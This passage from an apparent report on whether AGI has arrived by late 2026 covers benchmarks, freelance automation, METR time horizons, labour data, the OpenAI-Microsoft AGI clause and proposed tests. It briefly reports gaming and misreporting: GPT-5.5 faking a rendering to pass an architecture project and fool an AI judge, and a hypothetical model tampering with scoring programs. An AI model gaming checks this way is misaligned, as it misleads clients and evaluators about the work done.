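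The tasks are also better specified than most office work. Each request includes everything the model needs to know, and when Patwardhan and colleagues removed some of this context, the models did worse. In an office, finding out what a task requires can take longer than doing it. GDPval also leaves out work that depends on conversations, proprietary software or unwritten knowledge.

These scores are for models from 2025, several generations before Astra. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026) noted that OpenAI didn't publish a GDPval score when it launched Astra. GDPval comes closest of OpenAI's benchmarks to the Charter's definition of AGI. OpenAI had good reason to publish an impressive result, so the missing score counts against Greg Brockman's claim, but only slightly, because there are innocent explanations. For example, human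 grading is slow and expensive, and OpenAI may have preferred newer tests.

### Real freelance projects

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected projects that clients had, in most cases, already paid for. They bought the finished work from freelancers, mainly on the online marketplace Upwork, along with the client's instructions and files. The final set has 240 projects, with a median price of $200 and a median working time of 11.5 hours. One project was to make a new 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone, and another was to make a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company.

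An AI agent has to complete the whole project. Three people then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether it is at least as good and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that pass.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or six, mostly cheap ones worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991. The best rate reached 15.8% by July 2026, with Claude Fable 5, according to *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that runs the index with the data company Scale AI. *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?*, an article on the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen, gives the ranking for 10 November. Fable 5.2 led with 41.3%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra with 20.8%.

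The Center for AI Safety says that the best rate is doubling every three months and that AI may soon do all remote work faster and more cheaply than people. The rate did rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in about 13 months, which is about four doublings. But it can double only once more, to about 83%, because it can't exceed 100%.

Better software around the models explains some of the rise. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes an early budget of $30 a project. By July each agent had at least $50, up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent to criticise its work. Customers can set up agents the same way, so the higher scores are legitimate, but they don't measure improvement in the models alone.

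Passing a project doesn't necessarily make the AI worth using. If a client tries AI first and hires a freelancer whenever it fails, this saves money only when

cost of the attempt + cost of checking it < chance of success × freelancer's fee

With a 41.3% chance of success and a $200 fee, the right-hand side is about $83, so an attempt that used the full $150 budget the centre set for Fable 5 would lose money. For a project with the average price of $633, the right-hand side is $261, so the same attempt would probably be worthwhile if the chance of success were the same.

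The projects come from 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. Mazeika and colleagues left out tutoring, teamwork and anything else that involves talking to the client, as well as work whose results take months to appear. They acknowledge that an AI could score 100% and still be worse than people at the kinds of work they didn't include.

### Reading a time horizon

METR uses a different unit, the time a task takes a skilled person. It times people on tasks that are mostly about software, has a model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. This length is measured in human working time, though people often take it for how long the model can work by itself. A model may need only five minutes to finish a task that takes a person two hours.

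For GPT-5, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a set of posts on the LessWrong forum, relays METR's figures of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Both come from the same curve. If it has the usual shape, these two points are enough to reconstruct it:

odds of success = (137 ÷ task length in minutes)^0.815

At 137 minutes the odds are 1, which means a 50% chance. At 25 minutes they are 5.48^0.815, or about 4, which means an 80% chance. The formula also gives the model's chances at other lengths:

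| Time a skilled person needs | GPT-5's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 99% |
| 9 minutes | 90% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 40 hours | 9% |

The top and bottom rows are rough estimates because they lie far from the two measured points. But the table shows how a journalist citing the 50% horizon could say a model handles two-hour tasks, while a manager who can tolerate only one failure in ten could trust the same model with only nine-minute tasks. The choice of success rate also affects how fast progress appears. Between o3 and GPT-5, the 50% horizon rose by about half, from 1 hour 32 minutes, while the 80% horizon rose by only a quarter, from 20 minutes.

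The result also depends on the choice of tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1*, which METR published in January 2026, used a larger set of tasks and raised the estimate of GPT-5's horizon to 214 minutes, although the model had not changed.

In May 2026 METR put the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. The horizon is the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, so estimating it requires tasks that the model usually completes and longer ones that it usually fails. If there are few longer ones, one lucky success could add many hours to the estimate. Writing more long tasks is expensive, because someone has to do them first. At $100 an hour, one attempt at a 100-hour task costs $10,000, and METR would want several attempts. In *AI R&D-relevant model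 capabilities are improving rapidly*, published on 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR said that the abilities they measure "are getting harder to measure".

Even reliable time horizons don't form a uniform scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. He found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks, but that difficulty rises steadily beyond 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth in earlier horizons may have come from models passing through the range between 2 and 30 minutes.

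### Why the measures disagree

By October 2025, AI nearly matched professionals on GDPval but could do almost none of the work in the Remote Labor Index. Mazeika and colleagues, who created the index, explain that GDPval mostly covers writing, web searches and administrative tasks, which many professions share. Their index has much more design, video and 3D work, and an agent fails a project if any important part is missing.

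The time horizon doesn't carry over to freelance work either. When the Center for AI Safety grouped its projects by how long they had taken people, the models were no less successful on the long ones. They could finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which professionals do quickly. A 16-hour horizon on METR's kinds of task is therefore no reason to expect the same horizon in architecture.

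In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares METR's results with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. He finds that the tasks AI can do in real research are far shorter than METR's results suggest. OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success also grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's chart would predict. He attributes these differences to benchmarks favouring clear-cut tasks that a program can mark. But employees choose which tasks to give an AI, and if they hand over harder ones as the models improve, the success rate at each task length will rise slowly even when progress is fast. Naam also had little or no data from Anthropic, whose models hold the top two places on the Remote Labor Index.

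Epoch AI tested six models on its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch sets for employees, even though two of them lead Epoch's capabilities index. This is only one employer's standard, but the tasks are more realistic than those in most benchmarks because Epoch would have needed someone to do this kind of work anyway.

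Scores also depend on how evaluators treat cheating. For a freelance architecture project, GPT-5.5 had to make a 3D model of a bathroom and a realistic picture of it. Its 3D model was malformed, and it faked the picture with an image generator. A person who opens the 3D file can see this at once. The AI judge that the centre built to do the same checks passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed only 6.25%. Time horizons have a similar problem. If a model passes 60 of 100 eight-hour tasks, but passes 15 of those by tampering with the scoring program, its 50% horizon is above eight hours if the cheating counts as success and below eight hours if it counts as failure, which is presumably how an employer would count it.

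The amount of supervision an AI needs matters as much. An AI that needs only a monthly meeting is closer to a colleague than one that someone must check every ten minutes, which is still a tool. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, describes telling the model to start a business that would earn him at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It considered 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sales staff about parks and water projects before those projects go out to bid. It read public agendas from 201 local governments to write the first issues.

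Mollick's request sets an earnings target and limits supervision, which makes it a better employment test than most benchmarks. The result will be how much money the business has made after a year, however good the plan looks now. He calls Fable 5.2 only "almost" AGI, under a definition limited to intellectual tasks on a computer, which he admits leaves out most actual jobs.

### What employers have done so far

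Businesses are adopting AI more slowly than its scores are rising. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) reports that the share of American firms using AI, as measured by a Census Bureau question, rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. Large companies are further ahead. In *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share reporting any effect on their operating profit stayed at 37%.

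These figures measure different things, and neither shows how much of the work AI does. A firm may tell the Census Bureau that it uses AI because one employee drafts letters with it. A company that is "scaling agents" may have thousands of them or a few pilot projects.

Young people may already be losing work because of AI. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, who track American payrolls, reported in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The title of their update begins "No Widespread Displacement", which suggests that older workers had mostly kept their jobs. AI may be doing the simple work that companies used to give beginners. Managers may also have stopped hiring beginners because they expect AI to do that work soon, in which case the employment figures partly measure sentiment.

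Freelancers have no long contracts, so they should notice changes early. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA, who followed 49,610 freelancers on Upwork from January 2021 to March 2026. Demand fell by about 7% in the categories most exposed to language models. Education, job history and client ratings also became worse predictors of who got hired, and price became a better one. A client who used to pay extra for an experienced copywriter may now hire a cheap one and use AI to improve the draft.

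By March 2026 the best published automation rate was still around 4%, so the market had begun to change when AI could complete very few of the index's projects alone. The 4% and the 7% cover different categories and aren't directly comparable. AI has also created some work. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November study with Upwork, finds that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. Both companies have an interest in that finding, but Upwork has the best data on it.

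Employment figures can also change for reasons unrelated to AI. Welingelichte Kringen reports that the Netherlands has 62,000 fewer self-employed people than a year ago, mainly because the government is checking more strictly for employees whom companies pass off as freelancers. The number of young freelancers in creative and language occupations fell from 13,000 to 11,000. AI may be part of the reason, but the national statistics office doesn't say whether it is.

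Productivity is even harder to interpret. The best evidence comes from single tasks and single firms, and gains there often shrink before they reach customers. In one case, programmers wrote far more code but released only somewhat more software.

### Would AGI show up in the statistics?

Many sceptics think these figures refute the insiders. They argue that if AGI existed, companies would already be using it everywhere, and we would see mass layoffs or a boom. Since we see neither, they conclude that AGI isn't here.

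The usual reply is that new technology spreads slowly. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that electricity and computers took years or decades to change the economy, and call adoption and growth lagging indicators. The economic historian Paul David explained in 1990 why electricity took so long. Steam-powered factories ran all their machines from one central shaft, and at first many owners replaced only the steam engine, with a big electric motor. The large gains came decades later, when new factories gave each machine its own motor and arranged the machines to suit the work.

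A rough calculation shows how little we should expect to see at first:

rise in output = share of firms using AI well × share of their work it does × gain on that work

If 5% of firms use it well, for 40% of their work, and get 50% more done in that part, national output rises by 1%. Growth often varies by that much from one year to the next, so nobody could be sure that AI was the cause. When half of firms use it well, the rise is 10%, and everyone will notice. (All the inputs are invented.)

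Ordinary statistics two months after the Astra launch are therefore almost no evidence against AGI. They would be nearly as likely if Brockman were right as if he were wrong, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. In five years they would be much stronger evidence. If the chance of seeing ordinary statistics by then is 0.2 with AGI and 0.9 without it, the ratio is 0.22, and someone who gave Brockman a 50% chance of being right should lower it to about 18%.

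Even then, AGI might exist but be too expensive to replace workers. Astra's best run on ARC-AGI-3, for instance, cost far more than paying people to play. A machine that could do every job for twice a person's wage would meet the usual definition of AGI but put nobody out of work. The inference also fails against views like Blaise Agüera y Arcas's, that a system can be general and still bad at most jobs.

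But the comparison with electricity gets weaker as the claim for AI gets stronger. An electric motor couldn't redesign the factory, but a system that could do almost any cognitive task could learn a company's software, write the manuals, fill in the regulator's forms and train the staff to work with it. If it needs years of human help to fit in, it lacks abilities we expect of a new employee. Laws, liability and customers' trust can hold back even a perfect worker, but they matter less in some markets, such as logo design, which requires no licence. So freelance design, translation and programming are better places to look for early signs than hospitals or national output. People who attribute the lack of visible effects in the statistics to slow diffusion should say when they expect them to appear, because otherwise no figures could count against their explanation.

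A boom wouldn't prove that AGI had arrived, either. The computer scientist Ernest Davis observes that a new technology often changes a whole process instead of doing what people did, so how closely a machine matches human abilities may not predict how useful it is. Automatic exchanges replaced most telephone operators without understanding speech. AI could likewise eliminate millions of jobs in customer service and bookkeeping even if it couldn't learn a new job.

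Tracking what happens to displaced workers afterwards would be more revealing. Mazeika and colleagues point out that the electronic calculator put human calculators out of work but couldn't do their next jobs. They think an AI able to do all current remote work, without having trained narrowly for it, could probably do new jobs as they arise. Suppose 1,000 translators lose their work to AI and retrain for occupations that didn't exist when the model finished training. If the same model can do those jobs too, after no more instruction than the translators received, it has passed a much harder test than any on Upwork today. It probably hasn't passed if the translators are still employed five years later.

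## Criteria agreed in advance, and who decides

Disputes over whether a machine has reached AGI are hard to settle when each side picks its standard after seeing what the machine can do. A few people have therefore tried to set the standard in advance. OpenAI and Microsoft did so in a contract, and for years a great deal of money depended on the wording.

### The contract

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to raise money, with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, explains that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once the company achieved AGI. OpenAI's Charter gave the public definition of AGI, but no court could have used its phrase "most economically valuable work" to determine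 the day those rights ended.

A 2023 agreement, whose terms The Information reported in December 2024, set a financial threshold instead. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. This makes sense as protection for an investor, but it is a poor definition of intelligence. A company could earn $100 billion by putting advertisements beside a mediocre chatbot, while a machine that could do every cognitive task might earn very little if five competitors sold the same thing at cost. The threshold was also less exact than it looks, because the systems only had to be able to generate the profits, and somebody would have had to forecast whether they could.

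A loose definition of AGI would let OpenAI declare it sooner, which would end Microsoft's rights sooner. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from a loose definition and Microsoft from a strict one, and neither had a financial reason to prefer the most accurate one.

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI announced a new agreement with Microsoft that required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). The agreement also made the panel's decision matter less, because Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032 whatever the panel decided. If the panel verified AGI, Microsoft would lose its share of OpenAI's revenue (though some payments would come later) and its exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to developers through its Azure cloud service. It would also lose access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise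 last through 2030.

A panel was better than letting OpenAI judge its own declaration. But the announcement didn't say who would choose the experts or what definition they would apply, and the panel could rule only if OpenAI declared AGI first.

On 27 April 2026, before anyone had to decide whether AGI had been reached, OpenAI and Microsoft replaced the AGI trigger in their contract with fixed dates. Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft run through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) adds that there is no longer a panel or any duty to announce AGI. OpenAI can now sell through any cloud provider. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI 20% of what it earns from selling OpenAI's models, and it can no longer lose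 its rights through a declaration of AGI.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, OpenAI's plan to sell through Amazon set off the talks, so the difficulty of defining AGI probably wasn't the main reason for the change. Still, two companies with excellent lawyers had tried for seven years to make a contract depend on AGI, and they ended up using fixed dates instead.

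The change makes Greg Brockman's claim about Astra four months later a little more credible, because he no longer had a contractual motive to exaggerate. But if OpenAI had formally declared AGI in March 2026, experts would have had to check the declaration, and nobody checked Brockman's claim in September.

### Metaculus's two lists

The forecasting site Metaculus needs written criteria because it scores people's predictions. Its list for "weakly general" AI comes from its question *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. It also has a harder list for "general" AI, which the play-money prediction market Manifold copied for its own question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*. Both lists require a single system to meet every criterion.

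| List | Criterion | State in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Pass the kind of Turing test that would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal | Obsolete, as the contest last ran in 2019, but models have passed similar tests |
| Weak | Score 90% on Winogrande, a test of ambiguous sentences | Probably met, but companies rarely report it now |
| Weak | Reach the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics from images of the pages, after training on fewer than ten SAT exams | Score met, training condition uncheckable |
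| Weak | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge within 100 hours of play | Apparently unmet |
| General | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, and judges who ask hard questions | Apparently unmet |
| General | Assemble a detailed model car from written instructions | Apparently unmet |
| General | Average 90% on MMLU, with at least 75% in each subject | Average met, subject minimum doubtful |
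| General | Solve 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, at the first attempt | Probably within reach, but few companies still use it |

A typical Winogrande-style problem is "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." The reader has to say what "it" refers to. Such problems were hard for computers when Metaculus wrote the question, but they have been public for years, so a high score may partly reflect memorization.

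GPT-4 scored above the SAT criterion's 75th percentile in 2023. The criterion also sensibly limits how many SAT exams the training data can include, but nobody outside the companies can now check this, because they train their models on a large part of the internet and don't publish the data.

The MMLU criterion may be impossible to meet honestly. In 2024 Aryo Gema and colleagues found errors in 57% of the virology questions they sampled from MMLU. A model that answered every virology question correctly could therefore score below 75% in the subject and fail the whole list.

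The human standards are odd too. Metaculus calls the weaker criteria "easily completable by a typical college-educated human", but they include a 75th-percentile SAT score, which three-quarters of test-takers don't reach. It claims only that at least some humans can meet the harder criteria.

The question about weakly general AI can resolve when someone demonstrates a system that meets the criteria, or when its developers make a "confident credible statement" that it does. Insiders' word could therefore settle the question if nobody objected. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote. Brockman's statement couldn't have settled either question, because he wasn't talking about these criteria. Metaculus still listed both as open in July 2026.

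Some forecasters doubt that even the harder list is hard enough. Traders on Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* have put the chance at 76% that the first system to meet the criteria won't deserve the name AGI. Very few people had traded, so the figure means little. The market's creator also plans to decide the outcome by whether they feel comfortable calling the system AGI, a subjective judgment of the kind the Metaculus question was designed to avoid.

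### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

On 30 December 2024 Gary Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI that October. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed on ten tasks and said that success on eight would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. They described four tasks as within reach of ordinary adults, two as requiring experts and four as testing the limits of the most proficient people. The order of their list suggests this grouping:

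| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film, including its plot twists, and know when to laugh; answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text; write engaging obituaries without invented facts; learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert |
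| The most proficient people | Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize; write screenplays good enough for an Oscar; make scientific discoveries good enough for a Nobel Prize; translate mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

If AI can do eight of the tasks, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If it can't, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. At those odds, Brundage should have accepted only if he thought his chance of winning was above 20,000/22,000, or about 91%. The bet is more informative than most insiders' enthusiasm, but both men promised to donate the same amounts whoever wins, so the loser mainly loses the right to choose the charity. An early forecast of Brundage's chance of winning, in Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, was 17%.

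Meeting the threshold of eight takes work that hardly any humans could do. Three of the tasks require books, screenplays or discoveries of prize-winning quality, with little or no human involvement, and a system that did all the other seven would still need one of these three. The bet therefore tests for something above the usual definition of AGI. It is easier in another way, because Marcus and Brundage excluded physical tasks such as cooking a meal in an unfamiliar kitchen.

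A panel of judges, whom both men must accept, will decide. The judges can consult anyone and take months if they need to. They are supposed to judge whether each task was feasible at a modest cost, for example a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, even if nobody had tried it. This prevents AI from losing only because no company wanted to build a system for a task such as writing obituaries. But the judges may have to guess what a system could have done, much as someone would have had to forecast OpenAI's profits.

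After the Astra launch, Marcus wrote that as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks in the bet (quoted in the Physics Forums thread *On Progress Toward AGI*). The mathematics task may be the first that an AI completes. Claude and Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is already in a form that a computer can check, but the bet requires a system to translate other people's papers into that form. Marcus and Brundage suggest testing the system on 20 papers from different areas and requiring it to get all of them right. A system that translates 90% of papers correctly would pass about one time in eight (0.9^20), and it would need about 97% accuracy to have an even chance.

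Astra also learned the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 quickly, but those are much simpler than most commercial video games. Alpöge's proof would be a stronger candidate for a Nobel-level discovery if Claude had needed less help, though the judges would first have to decide what counts as Nobel-level in mathematics, which has no Nobel Prize.

### Asking the experts

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey treated AGI as having arrived when most of its expert panel agreed that it existed, rather than when a system completed a fixed set of tasks. The panel can consider tests that nobody has thought of yet, and errors in the answer key of a virology test can't prevent a finding that AGI has arrived.

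A panel of experts may recognise AGI years after it arrives. If a system meets the definition in 2035 but the experts take five years to be convinced, anyone forecasting when the panel will agree should say 2040, even if they are certain about 2035. The panel's members are also forecasting their own future opinions, and they may influence one another. Under a majority rule, the official answer changes when the share who accept AGI goes from 49% to 51%, although hardly anyone has changed their mind. In the October 2026 Cybernews poll, 22.3% of researchers said that AGI already existed, so the answer under that rule would have been no.

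It also matters who counts as an expert. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* required agreement among "industry experts", and one trader refused to bet on those terms because they considered such experts biased.

On 10 September 2026 the AGI Society, which supports research on general intelligence, published its own comparison of Astra with the tests researchers had proposed over the decades. These tests include Turing's game, the coffee test, the Lovelace Test, in which a machine has to create something its designers can't explain, and a test by Hernández-Orallo and Dowe that generates new environments and adapts to each system's speed. The Society concluded that "there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI".

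For Turing's game and the Lovelace Test, the Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. That is weak evidence about Astra, since training a new model to work better may make it worse at passing for a human.

Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age that the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test. He may be right, but people could still agree on a set of tests and a rule for combining the results.

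### Is a threshold worth having?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think it is a mistake to look for the right threshold. In *AGI is not a milestone*, from AI as Normal Technology, they contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which clearly worked and changed the world almost at once. They expect AGI to be neither obvious nor sudden in its effects, because businesses take decades to make full use of a new technology.

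Narayanan and Kapoor also find a flaw in each common way of defining AGI. Definitions based on impact, such as the Charter's, depend on the world as well as the machine. Whether AI can outperform medical researchers, for example, depends partly on whether we let it run large experiments on patients, which no laboratory test can determine. Definitions based on how a system works inside require us to detect understanding, which nobody can observe directly. Definitions based on behaviour usually rely on benchmarks, which companies can learn to beat without making their products more useful. They conclude that people could recognise AGI only in retrospect, and that a company's declaration of AGI should make no difference to businesses or governments.

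Some researchers want to stop using AGI as a goal. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that the term creates an illusion of consensus, because people who use the same word seem to want the same thing. They prefer specific goals and a variety of approaches. The AI Now Institute regards the term as central to AI companies' marketing.

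Thresholds can be useful even though, as Narayanan and Kapoor rightly say, nothing sudden need happen when a system crosses one. People can give a threshold consequences by writing them into a contract or a law. The law needs a voting age, for example, although people don't become wise on their eighteenth birthday. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in the spring of 2025 that a declaration of AGI would have no implications for businesses, but at that time such a declaration could still have ended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology.

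Forecasts need thresholds most of all, because nobody can score a prediction without one. The threshold can be something other than AGI. In *AI and Its Consequences*, Khoja gives a 40% probability to a system that, among other things, misses fewer than 1% of blatant violations, and a 90% probability to AI agents that succeed at eight-hour software tasks half the time by the end of March 2027. These forecasts will be easier to check than any date for AGI.

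Governments may also need to know how close their rivals are to AGI. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that much of the danger comes from a long period of ambiguity before AGI arrives, when states are more likely to miscalculate. A shared definition might help, but only if each side can check whether the other has met it. Otherwise, a government may still assume the worst.

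For safety rules, thresholds for particular dangers seem more useful than one for AGI. OpenAI has a "Critical" level for hacking ability. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, OpenAI restricted Astra's most dangerous abilities to a small group of vetted users after the model reached that level. This didn't require anyone to decide whether Astra was AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want early warnings of AI that improves itself, and somebody will have to decide when to issue one. AGI is still worth defining, mainly so that predictions and announcements of it can be shown to be wrong.

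People who define AGI differently would go on arguing about whether it had arrived even if they agreed about everything Astra could do. This is a reason to doubt the suggestion in Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026) that we don't need a test because people would stop arguing if AGI had really arrived.

### Moving the goalposts

People who refuse to call any system AGI are often accused of moving the goalposts. The research firm Forrester accuses Marcus of this in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Marcus had helped write the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which is based on a well-educated adult. But when Huang announced AGI, Marcus turned to the ten tasks of the bet, some of which look more like superintelligence.

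Marcus published the ten tasks in December 2024, ten months before the definition and nearly two years before Astra, so he didn't invent them to keep Astra out. But he has endorsed two standards, and the bet's is much harder in places. If Astra's successor scores 100 on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale but can't write a decent screenplay, he will have to say which standard counts. Either way, his complaint about Huang stands, which was that declaring AGI without first defining it muddies the debate, as Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) reports.

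Definitions of artificial general intelligence have also become easier to meet. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* recalls that in 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight." According to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, most people in the field adopted narrower definitions when robotics fell behind the rest of computing. Brockman's definition covers only work on a computer, so a machine could meet it without being able to grease a car.

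The novelist and programmer Robin Sloan suspects that the industry benefits when the goal of AGI moves further away, because companies can keep asking for more money and electricity to reach it. In *AGI is here (and I feel fine)*, Sloan (2026) dates AGI to 2020, when OpenAI's GPT-3 could do many language tasks that nobody had specifically trained it for. He imagines taking the models of 2026 back to GPT-3's creators, and has no doubt they would say, "This is obviously AGI!" They might well, but that would be a first impression. If GPT-3's creators then spent a month asking the models to do their jobs, they might add requirements, and some of those would be reasonable.

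People may change a test because they have learned that it was a bad one. In the early 1900s, a German horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* uses him as an example of a false positive, since he was responding to people's unconscious cues. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst discovered this by having people ask questions whose answers they didn't know. This made the test harder without changing what it means to do arithmetic.

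A change to a test is fair if the reason for it would have been just as good had the result gone the other way. Pfungst's precaution was fair, because a questioner who gives away the answers spoils the test whether the horse is right or wrong. OpenAI's complaint about the standard harness for ARC-AGI-3 was also fair, even though it came after a poor score, because a harness that discards a model's reasoning would misrepresent what customers get even if the score were good. ARC Prize didn't change its criteria in September, since it had said at the benchmark's launch that a full score wouldn't prove AGI. It would be unfair for someone who had always treated the games as the decisive test to decide, only after Astra won them, that AGI must also be able to cook. Even a fair change should leave the old result on the record, and people who said that only a general intelligence could pass the old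 test should admit they were wrong.

### What would settle it

A conclusive test has to start from a definition of AGI that specifies which people the machine must match and at what. OpenAI's other description of AGI is "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney responded to it in comments to Information Age by asking, "Which humans? Smarter at what?" Without answers, two honest judges could disagree about whether the same performance meets the description.

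The tasks have to be new to the system and its developers. Since outsiders can't inspect the training data, someone independent should write the tasks after training ends, or keep them secret until the test. A specified group of people should do the same tasks under the same conditions, and the human baseline should include their failures so that the system isn't compared only with the people who succeeded.

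The company also has to name one model and one harness before the test starts, so that it can't pick the best results afterwards.

Limits on errors and cost are necessary because almost any task becomes possible with enough attempts and money. The bet's budget of a million dollars is far more than an obituary normally costs. Huxiu describes a shop in San Francisco that an AI ran by itself. The AI fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave carelessly and lost $62,000 in four months. It could do many of a manager's tasks, but no owner would have kept a human manager with those results.

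The judges shouldn't work for the company or depend on it for access, and they shouldn't know which work is the machine's. They also need to know beforehand what result would refute the claim. Suppose a system must succeed on 90% of a wide range of tasks, and the judges test it on 100 of them. A system whose true success rate is 85% would still get 90 or more right about one time in ten. So the judges might require 95 to pass, count anything below 85 as a failure, and give more tasks to a system that scores in between.

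Here is how Brockman's claim about Astra compares:

| Requirement | Astra in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Definition | None given |
| Unseen tasks | Yes for the private ARC-AGI-3 games, hard to confirm for many other tests |
| Human baseline | Yes for those games, but based on people who finished each level |
| One system and harness | One model, but two harnesses with very different scores |
| Limits on errors and cost | None set for the claim |
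| Independent judges | ARC Prize for the games, nobody for AGI |
| A result that would count as failure | None |

ARC Prize's test on the games meets several of these conditions, but Brockman's claim covers much more than the games test. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, calls it a historical claim, like saying that a certain phone began the smartphone era, and not the same as saying "We have measured AGI and Astra passed." Historians may one day agree with Brockman, but no test result could have made him withdraw his claim in September.

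OpenAI could have used the Charter's definition. Live Science reports that Astra ranked well below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on GDPval-AA v2, a version of the professional work benchmark run by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, and that it cost about 75% more per task on tests of general intelligence. If OpenAI had promised in advance that its new flagship would beat professionals at most of these jobs for less money, we could now say whether it had.

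Walsh, who doubts the claim, came closer to saying what would prove him wrong. He told Information Age that he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't, but he didn't set a deadline.
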